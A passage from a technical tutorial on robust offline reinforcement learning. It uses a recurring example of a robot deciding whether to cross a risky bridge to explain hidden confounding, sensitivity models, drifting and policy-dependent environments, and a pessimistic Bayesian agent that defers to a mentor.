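These results concern separate transitions. In the example, a complete record of each run helps, because a learner who sees action 1 twice in a row finds the run in C. Jia and colleagues remove this clue by putting extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, the collector tosses a coin to choose between an action that leaves the state as it is and one that redraws it from the data distribution. A single redraw breaks the link between one original step and the next. With 20 extra steps, the link survives in about one run in a million. The policy under evaluation never redraws, so its value stays the same, and the learner again needs exponentially many trajectories.

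The proof covers the evaluation of one given policy, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether finding a good policy is equally hard. Stronger assumptions can make learning possible. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists a 2024 result by Tkachuk and co-authors for linear value functions, which assumes that the class contains the value function of every policy and that the data cover every policy. Under these assumptions, a reasonable amount of data is enough for learning if it consists of trajectories, but not if it consists of separate transitions from an arbitrary distribution.

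### Longer histories and hidden-state models

In the bridge example, trajectories help if the dataset has several crossings from each day, because the outcome of one crossing gives information about the weather for the next. If it has only one crossing per day and the weather is independent from day to day, earlier outcomes give no information about the current weather.

One remedy is to include recent history in the state, for example the number of collapses so far today. This works if the history reveals the hidden factor and the data cover each history well enough. Long histories are hard to cover, because 20 crossings, each safe or not, have about a million possible histories. The mix of situations also has to stay the same. The policy in the table that stops after a collapse starts each day as if it were probably dry, so in the wet season it earns 1.4 per day, compared with 6.0 for taking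 the long road.

Importance sampling does not use states. It weights each recorded trajectory by the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the collector's. Jiang and Xie point out that the method therefore applies directly to partially observed problems, but the number of trajectories it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the collector chose between two actions by coin toss for 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million matches a given deterministic policy. The weights also require the collector's true probabilities. If the driver looked at the sky, these depend on the weather, which the file does not contain.

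The learner can also keep a set of POMDPs instead of Markov models. For the bridge, each POMDP would specify the share $w$ of wet days and the collapse probability $q$ on a wet day. With one crossing per day, the learner can estimate only the product $wq=0.01$. The pairs $(w,q)$ = (0.1, 0.1), (0.01, 1) and (1, 0.01) fit the records equally well, so the set must contain all of them. With two crossings per day, the learner can also estimate how often both end in a collapse, which is $wq^2=0.001$. Together these give $q=0.1$ and $w=0.1$, although even 5,000 days would contain only about five double collapses.

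A designer who wants to cover a wet season can then let $w$ range up to 1, which lowers the shortcut's worst case to −0.10. The set still contains only environments with two kinds of day, in which dry days are safe. If storms are a third kind, with a higher collapse rate, the true environment is outside the set again.

### Putting a limit on the hidden influence

If the hidden factor leaves no trace in the records, the designer can instead assume a limit on how strongly it influenced the collector. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that, for some number $\Lambda\ge1$,

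$$\frac1\Lambda\;\le\;\frac{\text{odds that the collector takes }a\text{ given }s\text{ and }u}{\text{odds that the collector takes }a\text{ given }s}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

With $\Lambda=1$ there is no confounding, and a very large $\Lambda$ allows almost any confounding. In the second town, the driver crosses on half of all days, so his overall odds of crossing are 1. His odds are 9 on dry days and 1/9 on wet days, so the assumption holds if $\Lambda$ is at least 9.

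Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the assumption limits how far the true transition probabilities can be from the recorded ones. An outcome can be more likely than in the records by a factor of at most

$$\beta=\pi_b(a\mid s)+\Lambda\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)),$$

and less likely by a similar limit $\alpha$, which has $1/\Lambda$ in place of $\Lambda$. This gives an ordinary rectangular uncertainty set. Here are the results for the robot with unlimited records, a recorded collapse rate of 0.01 and crossings on half of all days.

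| $\Lambda$ | Highest collapse rate in the set | Score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

At $\Lambda=9$ the worst case is exactly the second town, and the robot takes the long road. For two actions, Bruns-Smith and Zhou also give a closed formula for the worst-case value. It is a weighted average of the mean outcome and the mean of the worst $1/(1+\Lambda)$ share of recorded outcomes, which here is $0.556\times0.89+0.444\times(-0.10)=0.45$.

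Collecting more records would not change the table. Kallus and Zhou (2018) emphasise that this kind of ambiguity does not vanish as data accumulate. Their method handles a single decision and picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a baseline, such as current medical practice. If the true weights lie in the set that $\Lambda$ defines, that policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive closed formulas for a policy's worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the bounds can support important decisions only if the sensitivity model is correct.

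The condition is the same as in the first section, but here the data cannot confirm it even in principle, because $\Lambda=1$ and $\Lambda=9$ fit the two identical files equally well. Analysts often choose $\Lambda$ by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou give the example of a clinician who finds that smoking has an effective $\Lambda$ of 1.5, doubts that any hidden variable is twice as powerful, and therefore chooses 3. If the robot's designer reasoned this way from the effect of a vehicle's load on the drivers, the shortcut would score 0.78, and in the second town the robot would cross for an average of 0.45.

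*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends separating the claim that the data give a precise estimate under a model from the claim that the model is strong enough to identify the effect of an action. Sensitivity analysis measures how far the second claim can be relaxed before the recommendation changes. For the robot, the recommendation changes at $\Lambda\approx6.3$, and a designer can at least ask whether rain could plausibly change a driver's odds of crossing by that much.

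Even a well-chosen $\Lambda$ leaves two gaps. Each probability in the set is a multiple of a recorded rate, so an outcome with a recorded rate of zero keeps a probability of zero, as in a KL ball. $\Lambda$ also describes only the collector's behavior, so the set doesn't allow for the weather changing between the records and use. In the second town, the set for $\Lambda=9$ ends at 0.05, so it excludes a wet season.

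### Hidden factors over many steps

In a task with many steps, the errors can multiply. If a hidden factor can change a record's weight by a factor of 1.5 at each step, it can change the weight of a 20-step trajectory by a factor of about 3,300. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden factor. They warn that the learner may have to be "exponentially conservative" without such an assumption. Under their assumption, they characterise the exact range of long-run values that a given policy could have, consistent with the data and the sensitivity model. This range is difficult to compute, so they approximate it by gradient methods.

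Bruns-Smith and Zhou also assume that the environment draws the hidden factor afresh at each step, independently of the previous state, hidden factor and action. Any policy that uses only the observed states then faces an ordinary MDP, and the only remaining problem is confounding. The assumption holds for the robot if it makes one trip a day and the weather is independent from day to day, but not if it makes ten trips in the same weather. Unlike $\Lambda$, this assumption can be disproved from the records, because it implies that the observed transitions are Markov. For example, it is false if a collapse is more likely on a day that has already had one.

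*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a lower bound that does not need $\Lambda$. The bound uses the recorded outcome when the collector took the action being scored, and otherwise assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. For the shortcut this gives $0.5\times0.89+0.5\times(-10)\approx-4.56$. If the learner also had to score the long road from the same records, it would get −4.70, so it would choose the shortcut even in the second town. The bound is valid in both towns, but its value depends mostly on how often the driver took each action.

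One test of the idea used Atari games with part of the screen masked. In the Pong version, the demonstrator sees the opponent and the learner doesn't. The demonstrator shoots at the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so the learner's data make center shots look better than they are. Standard deep Q-learning failed to find an effective policy from these data. Across twelve games with hidden factors, the cautious version of the algorithm consistently did better than the standard one.

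The experiments support the method more than its theoretical guarantee. The theory assumes that the hidden factor is drawn anew at each step, but an opponent's position carries over from one frame to the next. The program also estimates the worst next state from a random sample of states, which may not include the true worst one.

Another approach uses recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one, such as umbrella sales on the day of a crossing. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Shi, Zhou and Gu on confounded POMDPs, which obtains valid intervals for a policy's value from such proxies under structural assumptions. The intervals are wider than they would be without confounding. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) adds pessimism for single-step decisions. It uses bridge functions, which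 adjust for the hidden factor through observed variables. The learner keeps every statistically plausible bridge function and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. This set accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but if the proxies carry too little information about the weather for a correct bridge function to exist, more data will not add one.

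## What if the environment changes or reacts to the agent?

So far, only the weather has changed the bridge's collapse probability. Real bridges age, and traffic wears them down. If $p$ changes while the robot works, the uncertainty set has to contain every value that $p$ takes. If the robot's crossings change $p$, the set has to contain the value that results from the robot's choice.

### A worst case that can change at every step

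Until now, the adversary has picked one environment from $\mathcal U$ and kept it. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, let it pick a new one at each step. The score of a policy is then

$$L_{\text{vary}}(\pi)=\min_{P_0,P_1,P_2,\ldots\in\,\mathcal U}\mathbb E\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\cdots\right].$$

This score can't exceed the earlier one, because the adversary can still choose the same environment every time. How much lower it is depends on the shape of the set and on what the adversary knows when it picks $P_t$.

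Grand-Clément compares an adversary that sees the current state and action, one that sees only the state, and one that has to choose before it learns the state. At the fork with two bridges home, where $p_1+p_2\le0.10$, choosing a bridge by coin toss still guarantees 0.45 if the adversary sees only that the robot is at the fork. If it also sees which bridge the robot has chosen, the guarantee falls to −0.10.

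These differences disappear for a state-action rectangular set, because the worst sequence of environments for a memoryless policy is a constant one. $L_{\text{vary}}$ therefore equals the ordinary robust score, and the learner has the same guarantee when the environment drifts inside the set. This also holds for a state-rectangular set if the adversary must choose before seeing the action. Both results follow from the step-by-step inequality used in the example of the robot and hidden weather.

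A rectangular set that is too cautious for a fixed environment can be accurate for one that reacts to the agent. For two bridges in a row that shared one batch of faulty bolts, the rectangular score was −1.09, but the true worst case was −0.10. If someone can move the bad bolts to the second bridge while the robot is on the first, both crossings have a collapse probability of 0.10, and the true worst case is −1.09.

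A worst-case return computed over fixed environments can be far too high if the environment changes over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and the agent earns 1 at each step where it stays in its current state. The adversary chooses the probability of sending the agent to each state, but these probabilities must be the same whichever state the agent is in. With $\gamma=0.9$, the worst fixed environment still gives the agent a return of about 5 out of a possible 10. An adversary that alternates between the two destinations can move the agent at every step, which reduces the return to 0.

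Drift also makes memory useless in some problems. At the fork with a left and a right turn, remembering which turn was rewarded raised the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 4.29. If the rewarded turn can switch between visits, the agent learns nothing from the first visit about the next, and the best guaranteed return is again 2.37.

### Drift that leaves the set

The inequality fails at any step where $P_t$ lies outside the set. If the distance from $P_t$ to the set is $d_t$ in total variation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action, the same argument gives a weaker floor:

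$$V\;\ge\;L(\pi)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}d_t.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a departure of 0.01 that lasts ten steps lowers the guarantee by at most 9.5 out of 100. A permanent departure of the same size lowers it by 99, as in the simulation lemma.

Suppose the bridge's $p$ starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.0005 with every trip. The robot's set ends at 0.03, so the score of 0.67 is a valid lower bound for 40 trips. If nobody updates the set, the score stays at 0.67 and the robot keeps crossing, even though the true value has fallen to −0.10 by trip 180.

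*Set-based value operators for non-stationary Markovian environments* (2022) simulated a changing wind field by drawing a new transition rule at random from the uncertainty set at every step. The robust policy's value varied by less than 0.1, the smallest variation among the policies compared.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) tested treatment policies on simulated patients whose dynamics had shifted. The training radii went up to 0.5, and the test radii went up to 1. At a test radius of 1, the robust policy trained with a radius of 0.5 kept the disease from progressing for 25.08 months on average, compared with 17.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 12.72 for continuous treatment. Robust training can help when the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set, although no theorem guarantees this. The shift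 stayed fixed during each test, so the result doesn't cover gradual drift.

### A set that grows with time

A designer who can limit the speed of change can let the set expand. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent knows the current environment exactly, a "snapshot" $P_{t_0}$, but not how it will evolve. If the next-state distributions move by at most $L_p$ per step in Wasserstein distance, the environment at time $t$ must lie in

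$$\mathcal U_t=\big\{P:\;W_1\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_{t_0}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p\,|t-t_0|\ \text{ for all } s,a\big\}.$$

Their algorithm, RATS, searches a tree of possible futures. At the agent's turns it takes the best action. At the environment's turns it moves as much probability as $\mathcal U_t$ allows toward the worst next state. The agent then acts once, takes a new snapshot and searches again. The algorithm limits how far each future environment can be from the snapshot, but not how far it can be from the environment one step earlier. This allows some jumps that the assumption forbids, so the algorithm errs toward caution. The search takes a lot of computation because the number of leaves grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

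The test of RATS resembles the robot's problem. An agent stands between two bridges, and the right-hand one leads to a nearer goal. Both are safe at first, but either can become slippery, with a probability of up to 0.45 of slipping to each side. A planner that assumes the snapshot will stay accurate always goes right. RATS always goes left, where the longer route leaves more room for error. RATS does worse than the snapshot planner if only the left bridge becomes slippery, and better if only the right one does. Its return varies less across the ways the bridges can change, and it has the best average return over the worst 5% of runs.

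### When the limit on the speed is wrong

Suppose an engineer inspects the bridge and finds $p=0.01$, and the designer assumes that $p$ rises by at most 0.0005 per trip. On trip $k$ after the inspection, the shortcut scores $0.89-0.0055k$, so the robot crosses for 52 trips and then takes the long road until the next inspection. If the assumption is right, the robot earns at least 7.5 more over those 52 trips than it would on the long road.

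If $p$ rises by 0.002 per trip, the shortcut becomes worse than the long road on trip 14. On trip 52, the robot's worst-case score is 0.60, but its average return is −0.25. Over all 52 trips, it earns 15.2 less than it would have on the long road. The average return on trip $k$ is $0.0165k$ below the score, so the gap grows with the time since the last inspection. An inspection every ten trips would limit the gap to 0.165. No limit on gradual change covers a flood that damages the bridge overnight, because $p$ would then jump.

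Longer tasks make the dependence on the speed limit steeper. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, bound how much the robust value of a policy can change over $t$ steps. If the next-state distributions change by at most $L_P$ per step (in summed absolute differences) and rewards by at most $L_r$, the change in value is at most

$$t\left(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r\right).$$

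With fixed rewards, $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.0002$, the bound grows by 1.98 per step. After 51 steps it exceeds 100, the largest possible return, and is uninformative. If the environment changes five times as fast as assumed, this happens after about ten steps.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson state a much smaller bound of $|t-t_0|(L_p+L_r)/(1-\gamma)$ on the difference between a policy's values in two snapshots. Their proof works only if the values of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, which their assumptions do not ensure. If the good state and the trap in the earlier example are 1 apart, a change of 0.01 in the transition probability can lower the policy's value by up to 49.7, while their bound allows a difference of at most 1. The bridge experiment doesn't depend on this bound because its search reached the end of every run.

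### What slow drift does to trained policies

Zouitine and colleagues also trained neural-network policies against an adversary that can change a simulated robot's physical parameters, such as masses, by only a small amount per step. They scaled each of three parameters to run from 0 to 1 and set the per-step limit to 0.001. In the version with theoretical guarantees, the agent sees the current parameters. Without that information, the best policy may need memory and the learning procedure may not converge.

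The table gives average scores over five MuJoCo tasks, scaled so that TD3, an ordinary non-robust algorithm, scores 0 and M2TD3, the worst-case method of Tanabe and colleagues, scores 1.

| Training method | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adversary, agent sees parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Slow adversary, agent sees only the state | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
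| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 (adversary moves freely) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A realistic speed limit therefore greatly improved performance against slow drift and on average. It did not clearly help when the parameters stayed at their worst values, where scores varied so much between training runs that most of the differences mean little.

Zouitine and colleagues then let the parameters move up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the training limit, and report that their policies still did better than the others. But the parameters moved at random in this test. An adversary that used the extra speed to do as much harm as possible would be a harder test of what happens when the limit is wrong.

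### Old records and old beliefs

The robot rarely has an inspection, and usually has to estimate the current $p$ from past crossings. Old records reduce sampling error but describe a bridge that no longer exists. If $p$ changes by at most $\rho$ per crossing and the robot averages the last $n$ records, the normal approximation gives a total error of about

$$\frac{0.195}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\rho n}{2}.$$

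The best window has $n=(0.195/\rho)^{2/3}$ records, which makes the error proportional to $\rho^{1/3}$. With $\rho=0.0001$, the robot should keep 156 records. Its uncertainty set ends at about 0.033 and the shortcut scores 0.63, so it crosses. With $\rho=0.0005$, the best window has 53 records, the set ends at 0.05, and the robot takes the long road. At that same speed of change, the robot could make 52 crossings after an inspection. Collecting more records doesn't help in either case, because they are too old by the time the robot has them.

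*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) finds the same exponent for Wasserstein sets in optimisation problems without states. When drift is fast, it is best to use only the latest observation, and the radius then grows in proportion to $\rho$. For learned models of physical systems, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) similarly splits the error in a policy's predicted return into a part from the model's uncertainty and a part from drift in the retained data. Its algorithm limits the second part by discarding old data, using either a sliding window or periodic resets, but it is optimistic, whereas the robot is pessimistic.

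A Bayesian learner has the same problem if its hypotheses treat $p$ as constant. Suppose the robot considers only $p=0.01$ and $p=0.10$, starts out thinking them equally likely, and sees ten collapses in 1,000 crossings. It is then almost certain that $p=0.01$. If the bridge now deteriorates to $p=0.10$, it takes about 470 more crossings, on average, for the probability of the second hypothesis to climb back to 5%, which returns it to the set $\mathcal M^{0.95}$. Over those crossings the robot loses about 330 compared with taking the long road.

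*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of training robust policies makes them start out cautious and become less so during a run. The simulator draws an unknown parameter once per run, and the policy learns to infer it and then rely on the estimate. The expected size of the uncertainty about the parameter, which the paper calls ambiguity, can never increase during a run.

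In one test, a policy invested in an asset whose average return switched from positive to negative halfway through. The policy trained in the fixed-draw simulator kept investing long after the switch. A policy trained in a simulator where the average return drifts earned less before the switch because it invested less, but it cut its investment much faster afterward and did better overall. On real market data, policies trained with lasting ambiguity were also better at hedging (offsetting the risk of a financial contract).

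The robot can likewise assume that a sound bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad before each crossing. After a long safe stretch, it then gives $p=0.10$ a probability of about 1%. A single collapse raises this to about 10%, which is enough to bring the hypothesis back into the set, so the robot switches to the long road. The drawback is that a sound bridge also collapses about once in 100 crossings, so the robot may abandon a sound bridge, and on the long road it gathers no evidence that could bring it back.

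### A bridge that wears out with use

Now suppose that $p$ depends on the robot's own policy. Let $f$ be the share of trips on which it takes the shortcut, and let the collapse probability be $0.01+0.09f$, because heavy use leaves less time for repairs. The average reward per trip is

$$0.6(1-f)+f\big[1-11(0.01+0.09f)\big]=0.6+f(0.29-0.99f).$$

| Policy | $f$ | Collapse probability | Average reward |
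|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long road | 0 | 0.010 | 0.600 |
| Best policy, given its own effect | 0.146 | 0.023 | 0.621 |
| Stable policy | 0.293 | 0.036 | 0.600 |
| Half of all trips | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.498 |
| Always the shortcut | 1 | 0.100 | −0.100 |

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework in which each policy $\pi$ brings about its own environment $P_\pi$, and rewards may also depend on $\pi$. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises $V(\pi,P_\pi)$, its value in the environment it causes. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable if it maximises $V(\pi,P_{\pi_S})$ over $\pi$, so a learner who takes the resulting environment as given has no reason to change policy.

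At $f=0.293$, the shortcut is worth 0.6, the same as the long road, so the policy is stable. But the robot gains nothing from having a shortcut. A learner that takes $p$ as given ignores that each extra crossing makes all the others more dangerous.

Retraining may not reach the stable policy. If the robot starts on the long road, it measures $p=0.01$, values the shortcut at 0.89 and takes it on every trip. It then measures $p=0.10$ and moves every trip back to the long road. It alternates between the two and averages 0.25. Pessimism with a total variation radius of 0.02 doesn't stop this cycle, because the shortcut still scores 0.67 after each period on the long road.

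Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner adds a regularisation term to its objective and the environment does not react too strongly. For the robot, we can subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ from the objective. With $\lambda=2$, retraining moves $f$ from 0 to 0.145, then 0.073, then 0.109, and $f$ settles at 0.097 with an average reward of 0.619. Retraining converges for any $\lambda$ above 0.99. This penalty happens to push the robot toward the best policy, because the shortcut gets worse with use. If traffic improved the shortcut, for example by keeping the path clear, the penalty would push the robot away from the best policy.

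*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that convergence requires strong assumptions about the environment's sensitivity to the policy, and that without them a deterministic stable policy may not exist. The bridge has no such policy, since always crossing and never crossing both give the robot a reason to switch. With a weaker reaction, say $p=0.01+0.02f$, always crossing is stable and retraining finds it immediately. That policy earns 0.67, while the best policy crosses on 66% of trips and earns 0.696, so retraining can converge to a suboptimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that earlier work and its extensions all pursued stable policies, and looks instead for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

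When the environment reacts to the policy, a pessimistic learner's guarantee requires $P_{\hat\pi}\in\mathcal U$, meaning that the uncertainty set must contain the environment that results from the chosen policy. Records from a quiet period give a set with an upper limit of 0.03, which contains the environment in which the robot collected them. The robot then crosses on every trip because its score is 0.67, which raises the true value to 0.10, outside the set.

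An uncertainty set from 0.01 to 0.10 contains every environment that the robot could cause, so the guarantee holds again. The score is then $0.6-0.7f$, so the robot never crosses. It loses only 0.021 per trip here, but the designer has to know how much the environment can react, and records from a single policy don't contain this information.

### Learners that compare actions one at a time

Other agents may react to a policy before the learner acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of human drivers who anticipate a self-driving car's style and users who adapt to a recommendation system. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and co-authors on processes in which rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. In these processes, value-based learners, which estimate a value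 for each action and prefer higher-valued actions, can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best one given the environment that the policy causes. The learners may also fail to converge to an optimal policy.

The bridge shows both problems. At the best policy, with $f=0.146$, the shortcut is worth 0.745 and the long road 0.6. A value-based learner therefore crosses more often, which moves it away from the optimum. The only ratifiable policy is the stable one at $f=0.293$. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't hold that mixture either, so it swings between the two roads. Its estimates compare the actions under the current policy and don't measure how the values would change if the policy did.

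In Newcomb's problem, the loss is much larger. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its individual choices, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the policy's probability of taking only that box. Whatever that probability is, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average than taking only the opaque one. A value-based learner therefore shifts toward taking both, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner ends up with $1,000 per round, whereas always taking only the opaque box would earn $1,000,000.

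A pessimistic learner also takes both boxes if its set contains only fixed environments, one for each probability from 0 to 1 that the box is full. Its worst case is an empty box, where taking both earns $1,000 and taking only that box earns nothing. The $1,000 guarantee is valid, but the learner gives up $999,000 because its set pairs the one-box policy with an empty box, even though the box would never be empty under that policy. Aryal and colleagues' agent, whose hypotheses can describe how the environment responds to a policy, takes one box.

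## What becomes of a Bayesian pessimistic agent when none of its hypotheses is true?

A designer could try to avoid the failures described so far by listing more environments, including ones with hidden weather, ones that wear out and ones that react to the robot. The Bayesian agent of Cohen and Hutter allows this, since its class $\mathcal M$ can be any countable list of environments, Markov or not. They prove that if the true environment is on the list, the agent will probably never be the first to do something dangerous, even when nobody has told it what counts as dangerous.

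### An agent that can ask

At each step the agent finds the policy with the highest worst-case value $Y$ over $\mathcal M^\beta$, the set of most probable hypotheses that together cover a share $\beta$ of its belief. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards that really occur must be at least slightly above 0, so a reward of exactly 0 is worse than any the agent will receive.

The agent also keeps a list of hypotheses about its mentor, and before acting it decides whether to let the mentor choose. It samples one environment and one mentor hypothesis according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that environment. If the result exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if $Y=0$, which means no policy has a positive worst-case value.

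Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Both results require the true environment and the mentor's real policy to be among the agent's hypotheses.

### The twin that stops paying

Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a robot with a rain sensor crossing in the rain. Formally, $E$ is a set of history-action pairs, so a program must be able to tell from the history and action alone whether $E$ is happening.

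The proof uses a twin of the true environment $P^*$. The twin behaves exactly like $P^*$ until $E$ happens, and from then on every reward is 0. Let $w$ be the prior probability of $P^*$ and $c\,w$ that of the twin.

As long as $E$ has not happened, the truth and the twin give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their posterior probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them stays at $c$. The twin is in $\mathcal M^\beta$ whenever its posterior probability is at least $1-\beta$. With the twin in the set, any policy that would cause $E$ has a worst case of 0. The agent doesn't cause $E$, because it prefers any policy with a positive worst case and lets the mentor decide if there is none.

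The twin could still drop out if the truth's posterior probability $w_t$ fell very low, because the twin's falls with it. To rule this out, consider the reciprocal $1/w_t$. After an observation $e$ it becomes

$$\frac1{w_{t+1}}=\frac{\sum_{P}w_t(P)\,P(e)}{w_t\,P^*(e)}.$$

Multiplying by $P^*(e)$ and summing over all $e$ gives the expected value. The factor $P^*(e)$ cancels, the numerators add up to 1, and the result is $1/w_t$. So $1/w_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A positive martingale has at most a $1/k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value, because otherwise someone could profit on average from a fair bet by selling whenever it got there. The truth's probability $w_t$ therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

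To see the cancellation in the robot example, suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to $p=0.01$, which is true, and $p=0.10$. The reciprocal of the posterior probability of the true value starts at 2. A safe crossing lowers it to about 1.91 and a collapse raises it to 11, so its average after one crossing is $0.99\times1.91+0.01\times11=2$.

The twin can drop out only if $w_t$ falls below $(1-\beta)/c$, so

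$$\Pr[\text{the agent is ever the first to cause }E]\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}.$$

If $w=0.001$ and $c=0.01$, a 99% guarantee needs $1-\beta=10^{-7}$, so the agent must consider hypotheses that together hold 99.99999% of its belief. With $\beta=0.95$ the bound is 5,000, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. Cohen and Hutter note that $w$ can be raised by letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent takes over. At $w=0.5$ the agent needs only $1-\beta=5\times10^{-5}$. Such a period cannot raise $c$, because the truth and its twin fit the mentor's record equally well. The value of $c$ also depends on the event. A rare and complicated event usually has a less probable twin, so no single $\beta$ covers all events.

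### Two uses of one assumption

The proof requires the true environment to be in the class, because the factor $P^*(e)$ cancels only if the data come from the hypothesis whose probability the agent is tracking. It also requires the twin to be in the class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by admitting every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, which are loose enough for a program to check for $E$ at every step. They remark that any class would work if it contained the twin of each of its members.

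If the class has no twins, the robot can make the familiar mistake of overestimating the value of crossing in conditions its records don't cover. Suppose its records come from dry days and its only hypothesis is that $p=0.01$ in all weather, but rain raises $p$ to 0.10. It expects 0.89 from its first crossing in the rain, but the true average is −0.10.

If we add the twin for crossing in the rain, with $c=0.01$, it has a probability of about 0.0099, which dry-weather records never change. A robot with $\beta=0.95$ leaves the twin out and crosses. A robot with $\beta=0.995$ includes it and stays on the long road when it rains. Both hypotheses are false, since rain neither leaves the bridge at 0.01 nor ends all reward, but this robot still makes the right choice.

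So this part of the guarantee can hold even when no hypothesis is true. Suppose there are $n$ hypotheses and each has a twin with $c$ times its probability. Before $E$ happens, the most probable of the $n$ always has a posterior probability of at least $1/((1+c)n)$, and its twin has at least $c$ times that. If $1-\beta$ is no larger than $c/((1+c)n)$, some twin is always in the set, whatever the true environment is. For two hypotheses and $c=0.01$, $\beta=0.996$ is enough. Cohen and Hutter's own class is infinite, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The most probable hypothesis there can have an arbitrarily small probability, and they need the true environment to be in the class to get a lower bound.

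The protection ends once the event has a precedent. If the mentor crosses in the rain once and gets home, the positive reward rules out the twin. The robot then has only the hypothesis that $p=0.01$ in all weather, and it crosses whenever it rains. If the class contained the truth, it would still include the hypothesis that $p=0.10$ on rainy days.

### Ten collapses in a hundred crossings

The agent relies on its posterior for events that have already happened. Suppose the true probability of collapse per crossing is $p=0.10$ in all weather, but the robot's class contains only $p=0.01$ and $p=0.5$, with equal prior probabilities. Accurate records show a collapse in one of every ten crossings.

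| Recorded crossings | Collapses | Odds of $p=0.01$ against $p=0.5$ | Score of the shortcut, $\beta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 to 1 | −4.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 87 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 billion to 1 | 0.89 |

With no records, the robot takes the long road. After 20 crossings it has dropped the dangerous hypothesis, and it crosses, earning an average of −0.10. Raising $\beta$ to $1-10^{-7}$ delays the switch until roughly the 72nd crossing. The mentor doesn't prevent the switch either. Under both hypotheses, a mentor who always takes the long road earns 0.6, less than the 0.89 the robot expects, so the robot never asks for help.

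The average collapse rate in the record is 0.10. If $p$ were 0.01, the probability of ten or more collapses in 100 crossings would be about 8 in 100 million. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and $p=0.5$ fits the record even worse. An agent would need a separate test of fit to discover that both are wrong.

### The least bad hypothesis wins

On each observation, the log-probability under a hypothesis $Q$ is lower than under the true distribution by $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\|Q)$ on average. The log-odds between two hypotheses therefore shift, on average, by the difference between their divergences, in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller one. For the robot, the divergences are 0.144 for $p=0.01$ and 0.368 for $p=0.5$, so the log-odds shift toward 0.01 by an average of 0.224 per crossing. Over 100 crossings this adds up to 22.4, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{22.4}$,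 or about 5 billion, in the odds. The posterior settles on 0.01 if the true rate is below about 0.149, and on 0.5 if it is above.

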